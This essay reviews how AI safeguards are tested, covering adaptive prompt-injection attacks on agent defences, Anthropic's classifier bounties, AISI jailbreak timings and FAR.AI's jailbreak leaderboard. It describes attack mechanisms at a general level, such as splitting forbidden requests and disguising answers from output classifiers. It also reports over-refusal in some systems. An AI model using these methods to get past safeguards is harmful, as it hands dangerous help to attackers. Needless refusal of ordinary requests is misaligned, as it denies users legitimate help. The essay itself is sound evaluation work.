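Most of the twelve papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the attacks beat them on 98% and 100% of the forbidden requests tested.

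For prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues mainly used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that handle jobs such as email and travel bookings. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which an attack succeeded against agents built on each of two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
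| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks out trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

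In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the static attack never succeeded, even against the undefended model. A team could have added any of the seven defences, measured a 0% success rate, and wrongly credited the defence. Running the same attack on the undefended model, as Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019, would have shown that it also failed without the defence.

Part of the gap between the static and adaptive success rates comes from the number of tries. The static attack used one fixed template, while the adaptive attack counted as a success if any of up to 800 queries worked. The figures therefore don't isolate the benefit of adapting. This distinction matters little to an attacker who can keep trying. The successful searches in the table typically needed 13 to 110 queries.

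Against MELON, with a third model behind the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model was given no details of how the defence worked, and in 95% when it was given the published method and its implementation.

PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter in place, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues still see a use for filters, because they are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attackers. The researchers tested whether a determined attacker could get through, and deliberately put little weight on the resources this took.

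### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The entrants wrote prompt injections for 40 challenges and could watch how the agent reacted to each injection. Together they beat every challenge, according to the paper.

Counted by submissions, many of the defences looked strong. On one challenge with MELON and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, or about one in 250. With hundreds of people trying, that was enough. (The results also list a rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 on one challenge, which sits oddly with the claim that every challenge fell. Rounding might explain it, or the contest's stricter rule that the agent must also finish the user's own task.)

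The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison is a little unfair to the search, which got only one run at each scenario while many people attempted it independently. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Because every scenario had a working attack, the 69% is an estimate of the search's detection probability, obtained without planting flaws.

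### A defence left out of the study

Nasr and colleagues excluded designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent sets its plan before reading any untrusted material. In most of the chosen scenarios the attacker needs to change the agent's plan, so attacks on these designs would have been bound to fail. However, these designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL and other defences on agents running GPT-5.2. Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.0% to 0.7% of cases. A different class of attack, which plants misleading data instead of instructions, succeeded in 22.2% to 50.0% of cases against every defence except the strictest version of CaMeL, which stopped it completely. The defences that failed included two looser versions of CaMeL.

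As with the SpamBayes check, success against one class of attack was little evidence of success against another. The near-zero rates for hidden instructions may also understate the risk, since a static test found a 0% attack success rate for GPT-5 Mini before an adaptive search reached 75%.

### Automating the attacker

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The best automated tool of the time had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied. It only partly succeeded against two of those four, both of which their own attacks broke completely.

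Language models now do some of the work of breaking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an AI agent could break defences for image classifiers without human help. The agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises. These figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do, but they suggest that a high or low score on exercises is weak evidence of how an agent will do on real code.

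By October 2025, the attacking models that Nasr and colleagues trained took as input the methods section of the paper describing the defence under attack. Given the details of MELON, their search quickly found, without human help, how to make an injection behave differently during the hidden check. People still chose the type of attack for each defence and decided how to score the attempts. They also had to check successes by hand, because an automated attacker can sometimes earn a high score without breaking the defence.

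Automated attacks that take little effort to run would let authors test their own defences much harder before publishing. But if the authors then adjust a defence until the automated attack fails, that failure is much weaker evidence that other attacks would fail too. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against using their attacks as a target.

### How much the record proves

Adding up the four studies gives the following totals, where "fell" includes partial breaks.

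| Study | Examined | Fell | Main reason the authors' tests had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Weak attacks and simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7 | Attacks relied on gradients the defence had spoiled |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Adaptive attacks that suited the defence badly |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12 | Static prompts or weak automated attacks |
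| **Total** | **44** | **42** | |

Of the published defences in the set, 95% later fell. The papers on the two that survived had reported many successful attacks, so none of the null results in the set held up.

If these defences were typical, a new defence that only its authors had tested would have about a 5% chance of surviving an expert attack. Passing its authors' tests would not be a reason to raise this figure, because the broken defences had passed their authors' tests too.

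The defences aren't a random sample. The 2017 study covered the first papers published on its subject, and the 2018 study covered every paper at one conference that met its criteria. Across the two, 17 of 19 defences (89%) fell. In the 2020 and 2025 studies, the researchers chose their targets more freely, and all 25 defences fell.

The share of defences that fell also depends on which papers are counted. The 2018 study left out three papers from the same conference, two because they offered proofs and one because it claimed only black-box security. If all three had been included and had survived, the share for that conference would have been seven in twelve, or 58%, instead of seven in nine.

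Failed attempts to break a defence are also less likely to be published than successful ones. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem within their own study by reporting on every defence they initially selected, but nobody knows how many other researchers have attacked a defence and failed. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four studies, so the record shows what some of the most experienced attackers in the field can do. A typical criminal may be much less capable.

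There is also a bias in the other direction, because most of the image defences had passed review at a good conference and the language model defences were well known. Defences that nobody reviewed are probably worse.

We can't tell from this record how often authors' own tests catch a bad defence, because researchers who break their own idea usually drop it without publishing. The record includes only defences whose flaws their authors missed, so it is evidence about the value of a published null result.

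Independent testing is still the obvious remedy, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-testing defences for every ten that proposed them, partly because re-testing is laborious. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it. For the 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. By 2020 access to code had improved, and all thirteen defences had code that was either public or supplied on request.

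## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the counting of hours

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a defence against universal jailbreaks that Anthropic tested with a bug bounty.

The defence adds two classifiers to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. One checks the user's message and blocks it if it looks like an attempt to get forbidden help. The other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it, repeatedly estimating how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if that likelihood gets too high. An attacker has to get past both classifiers as well as Claude's own training to refuse.

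Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples written by language models. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is permitted and what is forbidden. The blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Language models then write many requests and answers of each kind, translate and reword them, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

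### The bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win the full prize, a single jailbreak had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model with a checklist graded the answers, and an answer passed if it had at least half the relevant detail an unguarded model would give. Participants knew how the defence worked. For most of the programme, they could submit an attempt, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

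Over two months, participants submitted 113 reports. None of the jailbreaks got all ten answers, though nine got more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and no participant had more than six across all their reports.

Anthropic reported more than 3,000 hours of effort by 183 active participants, defined as those who had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. To estimate the hours, Sharma and colleagues used logs to count the short periods in which each person had used the system, then adjusted the totals using a survey that asked participants how long they had worked. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but they warn that the self-reports may have made it too high.

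The mean estimate of 4,720 hours works out at about 26 hours for each of the 183 people. One team working for the same total time would probably have searched more deeply, because people working separately must each spend some of their hours learning the same things about the system.

One report did seem to get all ten answers. Sharma and colleagues found that a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier detected harm. They didn't count this as a universal jailbreak, since the classifier had worked. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but the error was still a serious flaw in the whole system, because an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed.

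The best partial successes mostly came from exploiting the checklist, either by rewording questions until they sounded harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the listed items. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that works on only some questions also reveals a gap. Anthropic's reason was that an amateur building a weapon needs help with many steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and the amateur has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each, independently of the others. The chance of getting ten good answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous because the answers are no longer independent: whatever works at one step will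 probably work at the next. Willison's objection is stronger for harms that need only one or two answers.

A bigger limitation was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A chatbot that refused everything would survive any search for jailbreaks, so a high refusal rate makes the failure to find one less informative. The null result also applied to a system that Anthropic considered impractical to release.

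### The public demonstration

Anthropic then built classifiers that used less compute and refused far fewer harmless requests. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreaks, they reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

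| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Apparently the later version, which added 0.38 percentage points to refusals |
| **Participants** | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| **Effort** | Two months, about 4,720 hours | One week, about 3,700 hours |
| **Questions** | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
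| **Feedback** | Usually one retry | Automatic grader, available throughout |
| **Top prize** | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| **Universal jailbreaks** | None | One, and one borderline |

The counts alone don't show that the second system was weaker. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, people in the bounty programme would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. By the rule of three, their null result rules out only rates above about one per 1,600 hours.

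If all four people who got eight answers are counted, the resulting rate would have given the bounty programme only a 0.6% chance of finding nothing. The difference between the tests would then need an explanation, and the table lists several. Anthropic thinks the automatic grader made the demonstration easier than a real attack, because a real attacker can only check an answer by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

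### Discoveries per thousand queries

Anthropic continued testing, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks against a version of the original design with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The people who found them said they had needed 27 hours on average. Two classes of attack had been getting past the classifiers. One splits a forbidden request into pieces and scatters them through a longer message. The other disguises the answer so that it looks harmless to the output classifier, which doesn't receive the question.

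The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Two later systems reduced computation by screening everything with a lightweight classifier and using a heavier one to check whatever the first flagged. The later of the two refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

The four systems received different amounts of testing, so Cunningham and colleagues compared them by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" found per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

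| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, even at the half-detail standard. The one high-risk vulnerability found took 30 hours to find. The total hours come from usage logs, but the finders estimated how long each discovery took.

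The query counts leave out anyone whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because some people seemed to be using their access for other purposes. Counting fewer queries raises the discovery rate, which makes the defence look weaker, but the filter could also leave out the work of a careful attacker whose queries were rarely refused.

The rates are imprecise. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have made 3.7 discoveries on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of making one or none. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their checklists, raised the top prize to $35,000 and paid less for narrow jailbreaks. Some of these changes probably made the testers more effective, in which case the defence improved by more than the figures suggest, but the published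 counts aren't enough to separate the two effects.

Participants in the bounty programme sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later got past Constitutional Classifiers with an automated black-box attack. The attack took months to develop, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

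### From "none found" to "how long it takes"

If experts eventually get past every defence, a better comparison is how much work they need. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For one leading model, an expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness and get help with biological misuse. For another, released six months later, getting such help took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

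This comparison involves only two models, and other jailbreak times vary widely. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, a model that takes about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse can take about 10 minutes for other harms. Times for the latest models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models with published parameters tend to be quick to jailbreak, because an attacker can easily train away their refusals and switch off any classifiers.

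In spring 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That is slightly less time than a jailbreak for biological misuse had taken several months earlier. The two kinds of request are too different for this to show that safeguards got weaker, but the published times don't show steady improvement either. A New York Times report reprinted as The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says AISI had still found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

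The asymmetry between finding an attack and finding none also applies to measuring time. An expert who succeeds after seven hours has shown that seven hours can be enough. Someone else might find a different jailbreak in one hour, so the measured time is an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, whereas a developer would prefer a lower limit.

Others measure difficulty differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates an attacker's cost in dollars for models including Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three for how easy it is to discover, with separate scores for how easy it is to use, how much it adds to an attacker's abilities and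 how widely it applies.

### Turning hours into an estimate of risk

A developer who knows that an expert needs seven hours still has to decide whether to release the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a method for making this decision in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a hypothetical developer argues that the expected harm from amateurs who misuse a chatbot will stay below a chosen threshold.

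Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers that person has obtained after each hour. The developer then adds the time a real attacker would need to get around account bans, and combines the results into a function E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

Next, the developer estimates how much harm attackers would do in a year:

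R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function p(t) is the chance that an attacker who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Experts estimate all four quantities.

Safeguards reduce p(t) by making the attacker's work take longer. If an attacker with an unguarded chatbot makes Q requests per hour, r requests take r/Q hours. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) hours, so

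p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The developer calculates R for a world with the guarded chatbot and for one without any chatbot. The difference is the risk the chatbot adds.

Suppose a project takes 800 hours and 200 requests with an unguarded chatbot. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and then works for every request raises the total to 807 hours. The extra seven hours would deter hardly anyone willing to work for 800.

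If the developer notices each jailbreak and fixes the weakness after three answers, the figure Clymer and colleagues use in their example, the attacker needs 67 jailbreaks. At seven hours each, they add 469 hours, for a total of 1,269. If 30% of attackers would work for 800 hours but only 10% would work for 1,269, the safeguards prevent two-thirds of the successes. The percentages are made up, and later jailbreaks might take less time if they are variations on the first. In this example, how long the first jailbreak takes matters much less than how quickly the developer fixes it.

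For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release. Their hypothetical developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning that the risk will exceed the threshold. Using illustrative numbers, they simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards. The risk took three months to reach the threshold because amateurs needed time to use the chatbot's help. The argument that the developer would have time to respond fails for attacks that take only a few days, which they leave as an open problem. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

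The deployed safeguards must also be at least as strong as the ones the red team tested, which can be hard to verify. After AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the model's safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

### Do testers resemble attackers?

For this estimate, Clymer and colleagues assume that red team members are, on average, more competent than the amateurs they stand in for, have similar resources and are well motivated. They define an amateur as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. To support the assumption, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

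Such testers would probably do better than a lone amateur. They can pick the easiest requests first, and a grader tells them when an answer is good enough. An amateur may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and jailbreaks can make mistakes more common. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaking methods to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other.

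It is harder for a bounty programme to match a real attacker's motivation. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first programme, or an estimated $20 or so per hour, which is not much for specialised work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with larger incentives, since they earned their reward once an answer contained half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Someone determined to build a weapon would have no reason to stop there. The average participant also worked for about 26 hours, while Clymer and colleagues count an attempt as serious only if it lasts at least two weeks.

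Comparing averages can also be misleading. Only four of the 339 people in the public demonstration got answers to all eight questions. The average participant failed, but any of the four could have posted a jailbreak online for others to copy. An amateur who copies a jailbreak can evade the safeguards as well as an expert can, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. Many amateurs might then succeed at once, although the risk calculation treats their attempts as independent.

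Clymer and colleagues anticipate some of this. Their red team searches the internet for new jailbreaks throughout the model's deployment, and the developer buys them on black markets when an amateur could afford them. These precautions can catch a jailbreak that somebody advertises but may miss one shared among a few people who trust each other.

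## Two jailbreak taxonomies turned into tests: FAR.AI and MLCommons

The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers chose their own attacks, so nobody knows what share of the possible jailbreaks they covered. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started from a taxonomy instead. It listed known jailbreak techniques, wrote software to combine them, and ran the same 1,500 combinations against four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks that worked on two of the models and none that worked on the other two.

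### FAR.AI's building blocks

The taxonomy has 67 techniques, which Timm and colleagues call primitives. It sorts them by the part they play in an attack.

| Kind | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the forbidden request, for instance as a gap to fill in a document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure, such as a claim of authority |
| Transform | 17 | Disguises the text, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image |
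| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first answer |

A complete attack, or variant, has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transform, and at most one follow-up. If every combination were valid, there would be 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7, or about 6 billion, variants. Timm and colleagues count only the valid combinations and still get more than 100 million.

Most of the techniques come from published research, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI rewrote them because developers quickly patch any prompt that circulates widely. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that few of the techniques work alone. He compares many of the most effective ones to "social engineering a rather credulous individual".

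### 1,500 variants and a three-stage filter

FAR.AI's software assembled 1,000 of the variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Each core strategy had a roughly equal share of both sets, so that a few strategies would not dominate either one.

The forbidden requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. There were 72 in each. Half stated a harmful purpose openly, and half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use. Trying every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so FAR.AI dropped weak variants early:

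| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

A variant that got through all three stages had worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, and FAR.AI counted it as a universal jailbreak for that domain. This table shows how many variants were universal in at least one domain in July 2026:

| Model | Random, out of 1,000 | Expert-chosen, out of 500 |
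|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the columns together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Many of these jailbreaks probably share most of their building blocks, so there are likely far fewer separate weaknesses.

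The attacks worked on Grok and Gemini, which makes the two null results more informative. If a model were as weak as Gemini, against which 1.8% of random variants worked, the chance of 1,000 random variants all failing would be less than one in ten million.

The first stage was also slightly harder for the two models that passed it, because FAR.AI ran them at a medium reasoning level and ran Grok and Gemini at their highest. Models usually resist jailbreaks better when they reason for longer.

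No universal jailbreak in biology worked on any of the four models, whereas ten had worked on Grok's previous version, Grok 4.3. Gleave's explanations are that developers started with biology, so they have had longer to work on it, and that some also refuse a wide range of harmless questions to be safe. He says that Claude Fable 5 switched him to a less capable model when he asked how sake is fermented.

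FAR.AI's figures fit the second explanation fairly well. When it sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, the developers' systems blocked between 81% and 100% of them before the model began to answer. Claude Fable 5's systems blocked every plain request in all five domains. The systems were right to block these requests, but the test included no harmless ones, so it doesn't show how much over-refusal contributed, as it may have for the prototype of Anthropic's classifiers.

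### Where the figure of $14,200 comes from

Timm and colleagues also express their results in dollars. Dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found gives about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. (FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. It can't have, since no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.)

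This division is impossible for a model with no jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues need another method. They imagine an attacker who draws variants from the pool at random and stops at the first one that proves to be universal. Leaving out a correction for near-duplicates, the average cost is

price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried

They calculate that confirming a variant is reliable enough takes 103 attempts. The number of variants an attacker must try depends on how common the working ones are. If 63 in 1,000 work, the attacker must try about 16 variants on average. If none of the 1,000 worked, the average could be anything from a few hundred to infinity.

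Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to estimate the attacker's minimum cost. No successes in 1,000 random variants gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the share that work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 variants on average. At 103 attempts per variant, that is about 34,000 attempts. The published bound of $14,200 therefore comes to 41 cents per attempt.

A share of 0.3% sounds tiny, but the pool is enormous. In a space of 100 million variants, it leaves room for 300,000 that work. (This treats the random sample as an even draw from the whole space, which is roughly what FAR.AI aimed for.)

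The results for expert-chosen variants may lower the upper limit for random ones. Expert-chosen variants were 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. None of the 500 tried on Claude Fable 5 worked, which gives an upper limit of 0.6% for expert-chosen variants. If expertise helped as much against Claude Fable 5 as it did against Grok, the limit for random variants would fall to about 0.05%, or 50,000 in 100 million. But the expert's sense of what works may come mostly from weaker models, and might be little help against Claude Fable 5.

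### What the bound does and doesn't cover

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This isn't quite right even for the attacker they imagine, because $14,200 is an average cost. If 0.3% of variants work, an attacker who tries them at random has a 26% chance of finding one that works within the first 100, for less than a third of $14,200.

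We can infer very little about other attackers from the bound. On Gemini, a random search needed about 56 variants for each universal jailbreak, while the expert needed about two. Someone who invents a new building block, or later reads one on a forum, isn't drawing from this pool. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their figure assumes an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and they suggest using it to compare models rather than as an absolute value.

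The bound is of little use for comparing the models that passed. It is $14,200 for every domain on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini. This is odd because the formula includes the price of an attempt, and the four models are priced differently. FAR.AI's random search on Grok cost about $3,650 (63 × $58) and made at least 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost at most about nine cents. At that price, the bound for Grok in biology would be around $3,100.

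FAR.AI therefore seems to have used the same price for every bound. If so, the figure depends on the test's settings, not on the model. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random variants and found nothing, the bound for the same model would have been about $142,000.

Timm and colleagues calculate costs for two attackers. One runs all 103 attempts on every variant, and the other tries each variant eight times and drops it unless at least four attempts succeed. Where they found jailbreaks, this quick screen made the search about 5 to 11 times cheaper. Where they found none, the bound is $14,200 for both attackers. This is also odd, because the screen should save the most money on a model that resists nearly everything, where the attacker drops almost every variant after eight attempts instead of 103. By the published formula, the screen should lower the bound by a factor of about 13, to roughly $1,100.

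This correction would not change the ranking of the models, since a model with no jailbreaks found still did much better than one with hundreds. But the advertised gap of "more than a hundredfold" might not hold. An attacker who uses the screen pays between $102 and $206 for a universal jailbreak on Grok, depending on the domain. Compared with $1,100, that supports a gap of at least five- to tenfold.

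### Successes that the scorer missed

FAR.AI used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score the answers on three criteria. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Some models now respond to a dangerous request with friendly but harmless advice. Crude scorers often count that as a jailbreak, and the three criteria guard against this mistake.

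Because it was strict, the scorer also missed real successes. FAR.AI's staff labeled 600 answers by hand and found that the scorer had accepted 2.3% of the failures but rejected 23.6% of the real successes.

If the scorer's misses were spread evenly, a variant would have to work on 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the scorer missed a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average and have about a one-in-twelve chance of reaching 54 out of 72 (75%).

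The scorer's misses must be less evenly spread than that. It also missed 27% of the successes on explosives, so with even misses a perfect jailbreak would score 73% there on average, yet Grok and Gemini both had universal jailbreaks in that category. The best jailbreaks probably get full, explicit answers that are easy to recognise, and the scorer probably makes most of its mistakes on thinner ones. But it could still have missed a jailbreak that got short, correct answers.

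The true miss rate may also be higher than 23.6%. FAR.AI measured that figure on Grok 4.3 and Gemini, using a sample with about equal numbers of answers that the scorer had accepted and rejected. Of the 206 rejected answers, 58 (28%) were real successes. In the full test, the scorer probably rejected far more answers than it accepted. If it accepted only one answer in ten, and 28% of the rest were real successes, it would have missed about 72% of all successes.

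The rate for the models that passed is unknown. FAR.AI checked 100 answers each from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its staff first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successes, all of which the scorer had rejected. They then reviewed the five again, without knowing how the scorer had marked them, and decided that all were failures. That left no real successes that the scorer could have missed. The sample included no answers from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

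Timm and colleagues argue that scoring errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the error rates are similar across models. The miss rates are similar for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), the only two models for which they could measure one. It would also help if people read the answers from the variants that came closest to succeeding on the models that passed, because if only one variant in 1,500 works, a random sample of answers is unlikely to include any from it.

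### Attacks that learn from refusals

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. Even its follow-up messages are fixed and don't change with the model's replies. Timm and colleagues say adaptive attacks would be too expensive to repeat across so many variants and requests, because each one has to search against the live model. They also note that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, while adaptive ones can be particularly effective there. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

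The technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models to measure how much persistence helps an attacker. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the rate rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Claude models, and about ninefold, to nearly 25%, for GPT-5.4. These figures count individual attacks rather than universal jailbreaks, and they come from older models than the ones FAR.AI tested. But they show that a low success rate for single prompts doesn't reliably predict a low rate for attacks over several turns.

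The models' ranking also changed. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had a fairly high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models over several turns. Leaving out adaptive attacks can therefore change which model looks safest, as well as how safe they all look.

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) suggest a better way to record a failed search. Their automated attacker tries to get an agent to carry out a harmful task. It invents up to ten plans, sends up to ten messages for each, and adjusts after every refusal. They record how many plans it took to succeed. If all ten fail, they record "more than ten", just as a medical study records that a patient still alive at its end survived at least that long. This result leaves open the possibility that an eleventh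 plan might succeed.

FAR.AI's null results are best read in the same way. Gleave says in the interview that people can still find a universal jailbreak in all of these models "with enough effort", and that people will likely put in more effort as the models become more capable.

### A standard that a model can only fail

FAR.AI built this asymmetry into its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets the standard if reasonable safeguards prevent the listed techniques, and combinations of them, from reliably getting dangerous help from the model. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks. A model that passes may still be insecure, and the launch statement describes the leaderboard as only "a floor".

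A failure is strong evidence, because the scorer wrongly accepts so few answers that its errors could hardly raise one useless variant to 75%, let alone hundreds. But FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct. Gleave cites an ETH Zurich study in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but also more recent Anthropic work that found almost no loss in newer models. He advises against relying on jailbroken models to make mistakes.

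FAR.AI plans to revise both the list of techniques and the leaderboard, and to add adaptive attacks in a later version.

### MLCommons sorts jailbreaks by how they work

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a different kind of test in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy that sorts jailbreaks by mechanism, meaning how they get past a model's safeguards. The taxonomy has four families, divided into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms.

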